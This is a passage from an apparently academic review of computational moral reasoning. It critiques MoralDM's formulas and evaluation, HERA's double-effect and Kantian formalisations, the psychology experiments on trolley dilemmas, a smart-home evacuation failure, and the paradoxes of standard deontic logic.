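The module accepts an analogy only if the similarity score is above a threshold and both cases have the same order-of-magnitude relation. Each accepted case then counts as one vote, and average similarity breaks ties.

If the two modules agree, MoralDM gives their shared answer. If only one has an answer, MoralDM uses that one. If they disagree, it uses the first-principles module's answer, and if neither has an answer, it gives no verdict. *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, 2009) changed the procedure for disagreements so that a very similar past case overrides the rules.

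### When 150 and −150 are "almost equal"

The printed rule calls two utilities *A* and *B* almost equal if

|*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|),

where *k* is between 0 and 1. In the traffic case, the difference is 300 and the larger absolute value is 150, so *k* would have to be at least 2. For the convoy, the utilities are 900 and −900, the difference is 1,800, and *k* would again have to be at least 2. The rule cannot produce the reported result in either case.

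Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues print the same rule and convoy figures in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, so a misprint in one paper does not explain the problem. In both papers, MoralDM starts *k* at 1 − |*A*/*B*|, which is 0 for the convoy, and adds an amount ɛ for a protected value. When *k* is below one half, ɛ is *k*/(1 − *k*), which is also 0 here, but the papers give it as 1. Even with ɛ at 1, *k* reaches only 1.

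Taken literally, the formulas give utilities that differ by an order of magnitude. The second first-principles rule would then apply, and MoralDM would divert the convoy and move the funds, contrary to the majority's choice in both cases. The working program presumably did something the printed formulas leave out.

Ignoring the minus signs would make the utilities count as almost equal, whether the rule compares the two options' totals or the lives lost with the lives saved. The rules printed in Dehghani's thesis compare losses with gains, but they keep the minus sign.

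| What the rule compares | Traffic funds | Smallest *k* for "almost equal" | Convoy | Smallest *k* for "almost equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilities, as printed | 150 and −150 | 2 | 900 and −900 | 2 |
| Total utilities without signs | 150 and 150 | 0 | 900 and 900 | 0 |
| Lives lost and lives saved, without signs | 50 and 200 | 0.75 | 100 and 1,000 | 0.9 |

Neither change makes the model respond gradually to numbers. In the second row, the two totals are always the same size, because every life saved by acting is a life lost by not acting. They would be almost equal even if acting saved a million people and cost one life.

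The third row fails, though it looks more promising, because the formula computes *k* from the same ratio that the rule then tests. For any pair of numbers, *k* therefore starts exactly at the boundary where they become "almost equal", which is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75 for the traffic funds and 0.9 for the convoy. A protected value raises *k* above that boundary, so the result is always "almost equal", however many lives acting would save.

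So for cases like these two, the formulas amount to a simple rule of ignoring the numbers whenever a protected value is at stake, rather than a graded sensitivity to quantity. That may describe some people well. But Dehghani and colleagues wanted *k* to capture differences of degree between cultures and contexts, and the published formulas do not do this.

The papers also disagree about how the cause of the harm should affect *k*. In the experiments they model, people accepted a sacrifice more readily if the action redirected the threat than if it moved the victim. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* reports this finding correctly but makes the program less sensitive to numbers when the action redirects the threat, which is backwards. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* states the finding the wrong way round. Dehghani's thesis gives the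 correct direction. The traffic and convoy results do not depend on this, since both options in each case have the same causal structure.

### Fifteen out of sixteen

Dehghani and colleagues tested MoralDM on four scenarios from one psychology study and on all 12 from Ritov and Baron. For each scenario, the analogy module's memory contained the other scenarios from the same study, already solved.

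| Source of scenarios | MoralDM | First principles alone | Analogy alone | Best constant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldmann and Dieterich | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ritov and Baron | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Dehghani and colleagues take the results as support for combining rules with analogy. Yet in each study, one module alone did as well as the whole system. Across all 16 scenarios, the combination got 15 right and analogy alone got 14. Analogy helped where the rules had gaps. For instance, the program had no rule that Israeli land was a protected value for Israelis, so the first-principles module could not answer a scenario about settlements. The analogy module solved it by comparing it with other scenarios, such as one about a nature preserve.

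Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, say they left out the MoralDM group's other dilemmas because the right answer is always "do nothing", so a system could do well by chance. Dehghani and colleagues' description of the Ritov and Baron scenarios is consistent with this. They report that utility theory fails to predict participants' responses in all of them, so where acting would save more, participants chose to do nothing. A program that always did nothing would therefore score 12 out of 12, one more than MoralDM. This baseline depends on how the group that built MoralDM read Ritov and Baron's data, since both statements come from that group.

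It also means that every solved case in the analogy module's memory had the same answer. A poor analogy would usually lead to the same verdict as a good one, so the 11 correct answers are weak evidence that the module picked out the morally relevant similarities.

The other four scenarios have a different problem. Dehghani and colleagues describe participants choosing between two versions of a dilemma. In one, a bomb is about to kill nine restaurant guests, and someone could throw it onto the patio, where it would kill one person. In the other, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb. But in Waldmann and Dieterich's *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, each of the 56 students saw only one version of each dilemma and rated from 1 to 6 whether the person in it should act. Average ratings were higher when the action redirected the bomb, train, virus or torpedo than when it moved or used the victims.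 The "majority choice" that MoralDM matched is therefore a difference between two groups' average ratings. This difference went the same way in all four dilemmas, so the rule "redirect the threat" also matches all four.

### "Do nothing" as a built-in rule

MoralDM's choices were almost bound to match those of the constant rule. In the logical form printed in the thesis, the third first-principles rule checks that a protected value is at stake and that the utilities are not an order of magnitude apart, then returns the option marked as inaction. It does not look for the option that spares a protected value. In the convoy case people die either way, so a rule that looked for an option without deaths would find none.

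The list of protected values was also close to the test material. It has ten entries, including people dying, fish going extinct, deforestation, factory workers losing their jobs and an army operating in a nature reserve. These entries determine which cases the inaction rule applies to. Someone who did not know the participants' answers could reasonably have left factory layoffs off the list, and the first rule would then have chosen the option with the higher utility. Dehghani also chose the similarity threshold for analogies, 0.45, because it performed best among values from 0.35 to 0.6 on four scenarios taken at random from the test set. With so few scenarios, this overlap between tuning and testing could noticeably affect the analogy score.

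Dehghani later found that "do nothing" was the wrong prediction for many people with protected values. He gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 students in Iran and asked about their protected values. Among those with a protected value against the loss involved, 89% refused to trade away an old forest and 85% refused to move support from one factory to a larger one. But 79% of those who held human life sacred would divert the food convoy, and 81% of those with a protected value about fish would let some species die out to save others. Many said it was right to sacrifice a smaller group for a larger one.

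Dehghani added a rule to MoralDM that permits sacrifice where the culture regards it as moral. With this rule, the program matched the Iranian majority in all four dilemmas. The rule was easy to add and anyone can read it, which is an advantage of explicit rules. But Dehghani wrote it after seeing the answers, so the match shows only that MoralDM can represent the Iranian pattern. Showing that it can predict such a pattern would require a test on new dilemmas, which Dehghani did not report.

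### Cases that a constant rule cannot solve

Blass and Forbus designed a harder test. They used both versions of Waldmann and Dieterich's four dilemmas, giving eight cases in four closely matched pairs. People favoured acting in one case of each pair but not in the other, so always choosing to do nothing would be right in only four of the eight. The two cases in a pair are also easy to confuse. For example, the case most similar to throwing the bomb is throwing a person onto the bomb, which has the opposite answer.

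Blass and Forbus's version of MoralDM makes the final decision by analogy alone. Searching all of memory would be too slow with a human-sized store of experience, so a retrieval program picks up to three cases by rough similarity, then compares their structure with the new case in detail. They gave this program three kinds of memory: one with individual solved cases, one with generalisations, and one with both. The system forms generalisations by merging similar cases and noting how often each fact appears. When a bomb case and a train case merge, the facts they share remain, while the facts about bombs and trains become less frequent and eventually drop out. As a benchmark, Blass and Forbus also ran an exhaustive search that compared the new case with every stored one.

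Blass and Forbus tested each case with every possible selection of the other seven in memory. Generalisations did as well as the exhaustive search, and both reached 100% accuracy with all seven cases. Retrieval from individual cases rose to nearly 100% accuracy with four cases in memory, then fell to 75% with seven. They explain the fall in the supplementary materials. For each test case, three of the other seven have the same kind of answer and four have the opposite kind. As memory fills up, the misleading cases can take every place in the retrieval list and keep out the helpful ones. Generalisations avoid this because they drop the surface details that make misleading cases look similar.

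This shows why a reasoner should store patterns as well as examples. The accuracy figures should be read with care, though, because the system could only answer correctly or give no answer. It rejects any analogy that implies something already known to be false about the new case. Someone facing a bomb cannot abstain in this way, since failing to answer in time amounts to doing nothing.

Much of the improvement with experience also comes from the greater chance that memory contains a helpful case. The system can succeed only if it has at least one of the three helpful cases. The chance of that is 3 in 7 (43%) with one case in memory and 34 in 35 (97%) with four. Blass and Forbus report that nearly every method succeeded once a single helpful case was present.

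They also report that, on the same eight cases, their exhaustive search beat the 2008 version, which never got above 75%. But according to Dehghani's thesis, four of the eight cases in the 2008 experiment came from Ritov and Baron, while all eight in 2015 came from Waldmann and Dieterich. So some of the difference may come from the cases rather than the method.

### The fact that decides the answer

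Before MoralDM draws any analogy, hand-written rules determine whether each option violates a protected value, how many people it affects, whether it is an action, and whether it prevents some other harm. They also determine whether the harm it causes is a means of preventing the larger harm or only a side effect. Each solved case in memory has a justification that includes these facts and the right choice. The justifications for the two bomb cases have the same structure except for the entry about means.

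Blass and Forbus write that their system followed the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect but not as a means, without being given it explicitly. They are right that nobody wrote "refuse if the harm is a means", but the rules supplied the distinction between means and side effects, and the solved cases paired it with the answers. The one-line rule "act unless the harm is a means" would get all eight cases right. The system learned that this distinction mattered and that bombs and trains did not. Learning to recognise a means in an ordinary description would be much harder, and Blass and Forbus leave it for future work.

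The distinction between means and side effect may also be the wrong one for describing people. In all four of Waldmann and Dieterich's pairs, the victims were a means whenever the action targeted them instead of the threat, so the eight cases cannot show which of these two factors people respond to. Waldmann and Dieterich separated the factors in a second experiment with 123 students. In a new version of the train dilemma, a switch redirects the train onto a loop, where it hits a bus with two passengers. Without the bus, the train would come back round and hit ten people, so the two passengers are a means of saving the ten even though the action targets the train.

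If people were following the principle, they should have rated the loop version like the one in which someone pushes the bus into the train's path. Instead, the average rating for acting was 4.74 out of 6 in the loop version, almost the same as the 4.85 for an ordinary side track, compared with 3.73 for pushing the bus onto the track. The ratings seemed to depend on whether the action moved the train or the victims. Blass and Forbus acknowledge criticism of the principle but consider it the simplest account of the results they simulate. Their system would probably get the loop case wrong, because its rules would mark the harm as a means, and not acting is the answer in all the closest solved cases with that mark.

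### Majorities and minorities

MoralDM's score treats a 51% majority the same as a 95% one. Suppose people split 55 to 45 on each of 12 scenarios. A model that always chose the majority answer would score 12 out of 12 but would predict only 55% of the individual answers. To describe such a group, a model should output the percentage of people who give each answer, and researchers should compare those percentages with the observed ones.

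Among the Iranians who held life sacred, 21% would not divert the convoy, so MoralDM's single answer is wrong for them. The program could do better if its list of protected values described one participant instead of a culture. A researcher could then compare its verdict with that participant's choice. This would suit the psychology, since people who hold a protected value are supposed to ignore quantity, while others in the same group may not.

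People in a majority can also make the same choice for different reasons. Dehghani distinguishes Iranians who diverted the convoy to maximise benefits from those who regarded life as sacred but accepted a sacrifice. Because the original utilitarian rule and the added sacrifice rule both select the option with the highest utility, a score based on choices cannot show which rule describes a given person. The evidence for the sacrifice rule therefore comes mainly from participants' explanations.

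### From prediction to advice

Blass and Forbus treat the majority's decision as the correct answer in their experiment, which is reasonable for a descriptive model. They also want machines to learn moral rules as people do, so that we can trust the machines to make the right decision on a motorway. That aim is prescriptive, and matching the majority's decision does not show that a machine's decision is right.

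In their supplementary materials, Blass and Forbus imagine a self-driving car that must either hit a child who has run out in front of a bridge or swerve off a cliff and kill its passenger. They argue that two sane and moral people could want different things here, and that each person's car should do what its passenger would have done. A car built on the majority's answer would instead override a passenger who disagreed. But following the passenger is not obviously right either, since the child has no say. Blass and Forbus make an exception for criminals and psychopaths, so somebody must still decide which personal norms a car may follow.

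Later work from Forbus's group is more cautious. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a system that learns norms from commands and from what people tell it, and combines the evidence for each norm mathematically. Such a system could learn racial stereotypes or outdated gender standards as easily as good manners if people taught it those. The paper therefore leaves moral norms to future work and argues that they "must be grounded in more than empirical matters".

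## The principle of double effect and Kant's tests written in logic

Blass and Forbus wrote that their version of MoralDM followed the principle of double effect after learning from solved cases. Other researchers write this principle, or one of Kant's, directly into a program. They first check whether the program's verdicts match what the moral theory implies. Separate evidence is needed to show whether ordinary people would agree with those verdicts.

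### Five clauses

The principle of double effect has its roots in Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad effects. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turn it into a formula that a computer can check. HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, is a software library that contains several moral principles. Its version of double effect builds on Bentzen's *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas* (2016). An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

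1. The action itself is morally good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

A modeller first builds a causal agency model of the situation. The model lists the available actions and possible consequences, each either true or false, and includes an equation for what brings about each consequence. The modeller also assigns each action and consequence a whole number for its moral value (its utility) and lists what the agent intends.

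The fourth clause needs a theory of causation. HERA uses but-for causation, in which one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The program checks this by intervention, setting the first event to false, overriding the equation that normally determines it, and recalculating whatever depends on it to see whether the second event still happens.

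### The two trolley dilemmas, clause by clause

HERA's model of the ordinary trolley dilemma has two equations:

- one person dies := the agent throws the switch
- five people die := the agent does not throw the switch

One person's death has a utility of −1 and that person's survival +1, while the deaths of the five have a utility of −5 and their survival +5. The agent intends to save the five. To test the fourth clause, which forbids using a harm as a means to the good, the program sets the one person's death to false while the agent still throws the switch. The five still survive, so the death was not a means of saving them.

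Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, add the footbridge. In HERA's notation, their model amounts to this:

- the man is dead on the track := the agent pushes him
- five people die := the man is not dead on the track

If the program now sets the man's death to false, the trolley kills the five. His death is therefore a but-for cause of their survival, and the push fails the fourth clause.

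| Clause | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action good or neutral | Passes (0) | Fails (−1) |
| 2. No bad consequence intended | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Good consequence intended | Passes (+5) | Passes (+5) |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | Passes | Fails |
| 5. Positive total | Passes (−1 + 5 = 4) | Passes (−1 + 5 = 4) |

The failure on the first clause is an input, because the 2019 paper assumes that pushing is inherently bad and gives it a value of −1. For the fourth clause, the modeller enters facts about what causes what, and the program derives from them that one death is a means and the other is not.

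The fifth clause is weaker than its traditional wording, which requires "proportionally grave reasons". Any total above zero satisfies the clause, so diverting a trolley from five people onto four would pass with a total of 1. The clause also does not compare the action with alternatives, so diverting the trolley onto the one person would satisfy all five clauses even if the agent could send it down an empty track.

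Checking a plan with many steps is much harder than checking one action. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, removing either leaves the room lit, so a test that removes one effect at a time would wrongly show that neither was a means of lighting it. A program therefore has to test combinations of effects. Thirty effects have more than a billion combinations, and each further effect doubles the number. Lindner and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst cases.

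### The man's death and his body

The verdict on the footbridge depends on how finely the modeller divides events. The man's body stops the trolley, and his death does not, but the 2019 model combines them into the single fact "dead on track". Suppose that a modeller separates them:

- the man is on the track := the agent pushes him
- the man dies := the man is on the track
- five people die := the man is not on the track

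Being on the track has a utility of 0 and dying has −1. If the program sets the death to false, the body is still on the track and the five still survive, so the death has become a side effect. Unless the modeller gives the push a negative value, all five clauses now permit the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because someone can redescribe almost any harm as a side effect of something very close to it.

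HERA's boat dilemma has this structure. An overloaded boat is about to sink, and throwing the biggest person overboard would save the other three. Lindner and colleagues report that double effect permits this, explaining that the man would have drowned anyway. But their clauses would permit it even if he would otherwise have lived. Suppose a helicopter could have rescued only him from the sinking boat. His death now depends on the crew's action, but the boat stays afloat because he has left it, whether or not he dies, so the fourth clause is satisfied. The total is still positive, at −1 + 3 = 2.

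A modeller could prevent this by giving a negative value to throwing a man overboard. The program would then reach the right verdict because the modeller had entered it.

### Adding belief, intention and time

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do at a given time. Ordinary logic can lead to false conclusions about such states. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic allows "the owner of the knife" to be replaced with "Moe", which yields the false conclusion that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The calculus blocks that substitution.

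It also tests for means differently. The program removes every statement about the people and things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still happens. On the footbridge, this removes the man's body along with his death, so distinguishing between the two no longer gets around the test. On the side track, the others are still saved when the man is removed.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and warn that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object. This is a serious problem for medicine. Suppose a drug cures a patient but makes her feel sick. Removing every statement about the patient also removes her cure, so the sickness counts as a means to the cure, and the fourth clause, taken literally, forbids the drug.

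Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the calculus on two trolley cases in which saving two people would kill a third. The program permitted throwing the switch but rejected pushing a person in front of the trolley, and each step took about a second or less. It derived the agent's intention to save the two from the premises that the agent knows its situation, ought to save them, and believes that it ought to. The researchers entered the duty to save the two by hand, though they would prefer the agent to derive it from something more basic.

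The principle can permit one action and forbid an identical one if the intentions behind them differ. Suppose two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Only the car without that intention complies with double effect. HERA could also represent this difference if the modeller listed the dog's death among the intentions of the car that likes killing dogs. The calculus can go further and derive intentions from beliefs and duties, and it can add up good and bad effects over a chosen period.

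This method requires that someone be able to inspect the machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that this rules out a complete black box, since anyone who asked such a system what it intends would have to trust its answer. Their logic is also undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every question in it. Their formal version omits one condition that appears in their informal statement of the principle, that the agent would rather not have had to act, because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would want in other circumstances.

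They also discuss the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which allows harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. Kamm proposed it for cases where most philosophers accept a harm that double effect forbids. But in their simulation, the push failed only the clause about means, so removing that clause and keeping the others unchanged would make the program permit the push as well.

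### Kant's formula of humanity

Kant's formula of humanity requires always treating people as ends and never merely as means. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) adds this formula to HERA. Its models also list the people involved, the goals of each action, and whom each action and consequence benefits or harms. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits them and none harms them.

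Lindner and Bentzen give two readings of "means". On the first, an agent treats you as a means if something that affects you helps to bring about the agent's goal. On the second, you are a means if any direct consequence of the action affects you. In the trolley dilemma, the person on the side track is not a means on the first reading, so the agent may throw the switch. On the second reading he is a means, and since no goal of the action benefits him, the agent may not throw it. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to the modeller.

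Even on the first reading, whether someone counts as a means can depend on how the case is encoded. In the model of a false promise, Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends to keep it forever, and the borrowing itself is encoded as affecting Alice. In the trolley model, only living or dying is encoded as affecting the person on the side track. If throwing the switch had been encoded as affecting him, he would count as a means on the first reading too.

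The test can forbid actions that harm nobody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Alice is happy, but her happiness is not one of his goals, so he treats her merely as a means. If he adds her happiness to his goals, the same gift becomes permissible. Double effect would allow the gift in both cases. Lindner and Bentzen accept that their principle is demanding, since under it you may take a taxi only if the driver's earnings are among your goals.

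The basic test permits letting a stranger drown, because doing so does not use her as a means. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a rule that the agent must choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. This rule favours rescue over doing nothing, but it ignores how much each person has at stake, so it would favour buying ice cream for two bystanders over saving one drowning woman. Lindner and Bentzen could not handle Kant's example of the man who wastes his talents, because enjoying life and developing a talent both benefit him.

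### Kant's formula of universal law

Under Kant's formula of universal law, people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to follow. A maxim is a personal rule of the form "I will do this for that purpose". Hooker and Kim's consistency test is related to this formula. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), a logic for Kant's formula.

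The agent wills a world in which everyone with the same purpose acts in the same way, and also wills to act on the maxim in that world. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. Two rules do much of the work. An agent who acts for a purpose must take the action to be a cause of that purpose, and whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it. Olson proves three results:

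| Maxim | Premises a person supplies | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to repay, to get travel money | Someone else wants travel money; a promise brings money only if the lender believes it; lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones | The promise is and is not a way to get money |
| Murder a rival candidate, to get and keep a job | Someone else wants the job ahead of the agent; murder secures it only if nobody murders the agent | The murder is and is not a way to secure the job |
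| Never help anyone, to have leisure | Everyone wants leisure; nobody can live without some help | The agent wills to be alive and not to be alive |

None of these premises is a rule against lying or killing, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions. The logic also accounts for an action's purpose. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life passes the test, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did the same.

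However, the premises are very strong. The third premise in the false-promise case implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust in promises to repay. If we add the true premise that somebody once made a false promise, then honest promises don't bring money either, and the logic also forbids honest borrowing. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most".

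The proof about murder depends on the killer's purpose. Someone who simply wants an enemy dead would still succeed in a world where everyone killed their enemies. Proving that this killing is forbidden would require an added premise, such as that somebody wants the killer dead.

Olson also derives a duty to help someone, but the logic attaches it to the original purpose, so the duty is to help someone in order to have leisure. If the premises include the fact that helping people does not produce leisure, the logic classifies this maxim as both obligatory and impermissible.

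Whether a maxim counts as permissible can also depend on how the agent describes the action. Olson's example is a murder described as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but might make the maxim permissible. The description is an input to the logic, and Olson cites philosophers who think that choosing the right one probably still requires moral judgment.

### Predicting which dilemmas feel harder

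The HERA group also used its models to predict which dilemmas people find harder. *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) divides dilemmas into two types. In Type 1, such as the trolley dilemma, acting harms someone who would otherwise be safe. In Type 2, such as the boat dilemma, the person whom the action kills would die anyway. The best action in a Type 2 dilemma is therefore worse for nobody and better for some, which economists call Pareto dominance. In Type 1, acting saves more lives, but neither option dominates the other. Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that this conflict would make Type 1 dilemmas feel harder.

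Sixty people recruited online saw pairs of dilemmas and chose the harder decision in each pair, on the understanding that they should aim to save lives. Besides the trolley and the boat, the study used a second Type 1 dilemma, in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets.

| Pair | Choices of the harder dilemma |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley (both Type 1) | 30 and 30 |
| Pregnancy (Type 1) and boat (Type 2) | 38 and 22 |
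| Trolley (Type 1) and boat (Type 2) | 44 and 16 |

All three results went the way the model predicted. The last is clear, but the second is borderline. Kuhnert and colleagues report it as significant at the 5% level, but an exact two-sided test on 38 against 22 gives a probability of 5.2%. The even split in the first pair fits the prediction of equal difficulty, though a true split of 60% to 40% could easily produce it in a sample of 60 people. Participants also rated the difficulty of their chosen dilemma from 0 to 100, and these ratings did not differ significantly within any pair.

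The larger weakness is that the boat dilemma was the only Type 2 dilemma in the experiment, so anything else that makes it feel easier would produce the same result. Kuhnert and colleagues had analysed another Type 2 dilemma, about shooting down a hijacked plane, but did not test it. *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the same experiment, so it does not count as a replication.

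The experiment also provides no support for double effect as a description of how people make moral judgments. HERA's double-effect clauses permit acting in both the trolley and the boat dilemmas, so they predict no difference between them. The experiment's prediction came from comparing utilitarianism with Pareto dominance.

### A moral grammar

In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), the legal scholar John Mikhail makes the much stronger claim that people judge moral cases by rules they follow unconsciously. He compares moral knowledge to knowledge of a language, whose speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. As Kuhnert and colleagues summarise the theory, one rule prohibits intentional battery (harmful contact) as a means, and another, the principle of double effect, governs battery as a side effect.

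Much of the evidence comes from a large study that Mikhail published with Marc Hauser and others in 2007. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that participants' choices fitted double effect regardless of their background or the order of the dilemmas. Many participants could not justify treating the cases differently, which is what the comparison with grammar would predict. The result about order is surprising, since order has changed people's answers in other experiments.

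Other rules could give the same answers as double effect, and loop cases distinguish it from some of them. Waldmann and Dieterich's loop dilemma has the same structure as the footbridge dilemma when written as HERA equations. The two bus passengers die if the agent acts, and the ten other people die unless those two do. The fourth clause must therefore forbid acting in both dilemmas, although participants rated acting in the loop much like diverting to an ordinary side track and well above pushing someone. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord bring in triple effect for the same reason. In one of Hauser's cases, people accepted throwing the switch even though double effect forbids it.

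A program that kept the −1 for pushing but dropped the fourth clause would match this pattern better, because it would permit the side track and the loop and forbid the push. The −1, which the modellers entered by hand, predicts people's answers in all three cases, while the clause about means gets one of them wrong.

*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) proposes that people object to pushing because it involves personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. Greene and colleagues distinguished the effect of personal force from those of physical contact and nearness, which counts against Pontier and colleagues' suggestion that distance explains judgments of the footbridge case. They also found that personal force mattered only when the agent intended the harm. *The Psychologist* describes a version in which a man accidentally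 knocks the victim off the bridge while trying to reach a switch. Participants judged him less harshly than if he had pushed the victim deliberately. Intention therefore matters, as double effect implies, but none of the principle's five clauses mentions personal force.

In *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) separately varied whether the harm was a means to preventing a greater one and whether causing it took personal force. They asked participants whether they would cause the harm. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers in the second experiment, which had 88 students, and in the third, which was larger and preregistered.

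| Kind of dilemma | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal, harm as side effect | 73% | 78% | Permits |
| Impersonal, harm as means | 44% | 56% | Forbids |
| Personal, harm as side effect | 55% | 66% | Permits |
| Personal, harm as means | 41% | 41% | Forbids |

In both experiments, judgments depended on whether the harm was a means, which supports part of Mikhail's theory. In Experiment 3, using harm as a means lowered acceptance by 22 points in impersonal dilemmas and 25 in personal ones, so the effect was similar with or without personal force. This differs from the earlier finding that the effects of the two factors depend on each other, but Ludwig and colleagues defined personal force more broadly. They counted steering a car into someone as personal, and steering it into scaffolding that falls on her as impersonal.

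The same figures show that double effect predicts individual answers poorly. If the four kinds of dilemma count equally, a program that predicted "yes" whenever the principle permits the harm and "no" whenever it forbids it would get about 62% of the answers in Experiment 3 right. A program that always predicted "yes" would get 60%. In Experiment 2, the figures are 61% and 53%. People may refuse to do something they consider permissible, so the principle might do better on a test that asked about permissibility.

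Personal force is not a complete explanation either. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, accepts that whether harm is a means or a side effect has a weak influence even without personal force. He adds that people dislike firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is more like pressing a switch than pushing.

### A house that would not evacuate

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe how their group rebuilt HERA and used double effect to control a simulated smart home. When a fire breaks out at night, the home should turn on the lights, so that people can see their way out, and start an evacuation. The developers had given the lights a utility of −1, because they use energy, and the people's safety a utility of +10. The program did not evacuate the house, because having the lights on was a bad consequence and a means to a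 good one, which the fourth clause forbids.

The program had applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher therefore distinguish proving that a program follows its rules from establishing that the rules are right. To prove that a robot followed Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, they used a model checker, a tool that searches all possible runs of a program. It confirmed that whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law, which protects the robot itself, every alternative broke the first or second law. To check the rules themselves, they test specific scenarios, such as whether the home always evacuates in a fire. This works only where people already know the right answer. Neither method can show that people reason by the same rules, which requires experiments like those of Ludwig and colleagues.

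The developers could not agree on how to repair the smart home. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating energy use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which makes it a side effect of the evacuation. That would solve the problem, but the same change made pushing the man off the footbridge permissible. A model checker could confirm that the program applies the five clauses correctly with or without the change. But the clauses don't specify when such a redescription is acceptable, so someone still has to decide that it is acceptable for an electricity bill and unacceptable for a man's death.

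## Rules with exceptions: the logic of reasons and people's judgments about queues

The smart home that would not evacuate applied its rule correctly, but the rule lacked an exception that any occupant could have supplied. Most everyday rules have such gaps. Parents who teach a child to keep promises don't add "unless somebody is drowning", but they would be alarmed if the child ignored a drowning man to keep one. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, observe that designers of software agents tend either to make forbidden actions unavailable or to give the agent rules it must follow. Neither approach lets the agent break a rule for a good reason.

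### Two failures of standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. In its standard version, O(p) means that p ought to be the case. The logic assumes a set of ideal worlds in which everyone does everything they should, and O(p) is true if p holds in all of them. Two principles follow:

- If p cannot be true without q, then O(p) implies O(q).
- O(p) and O(not p) are never both true.

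Ross's broken appointment leads to a contradiction. He ought to meet his friend, O(m), and he ought to prevent the accident, O(a), but he can't do both. Since preventing the accident rules out the meeting, the first principle turns O(a) into O(not m). The program now holds both O(m) and O(not m), which the second principle forbids. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program could derive any duty, even a duty to set fire to a hospital. A programmer can avoid this by deleting one of the two duties beforehand, but then the programmer has resolved the conflict instead of the program.

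The other failure concerns duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. Roderick Chisholm gave the standard example in 1963:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These four sentences are consistent in ordinary English but inconsistent in the logic. Jones goes in every ideal world, and in every ideal world he announces his visit if he goes, so he ought to announce it. But the third and fourth sentences imply that he ought not to.

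Rewriting the sentences doesn't help. If the second has the form "if he goes, then O(he tells them)", it is true just because Jones doesn't go, so it adds nothing. If the third has the form "O(if he does not go, he does not tell them)", it follows from the first, and the logic still implies that Jones, who is staying at home, ought to tell them he is coming.

James Forrester found an even shorter example. Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Suppose Smith does murder Jones. Then he ought to murder him gently, and since nobody can murder gently without murdering, the first principle implies that Smith ought to murder Jones.

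Machines will need duties of this kind because they will make mistakes. A car that has hit someone must stop, and an adviser that has given a patient wrong information must correct it. A logic that derives duties from ideal worlds, where these mistakes don't happen, gives poor guidance to an agent that has already made one.

### Reasons as defaults

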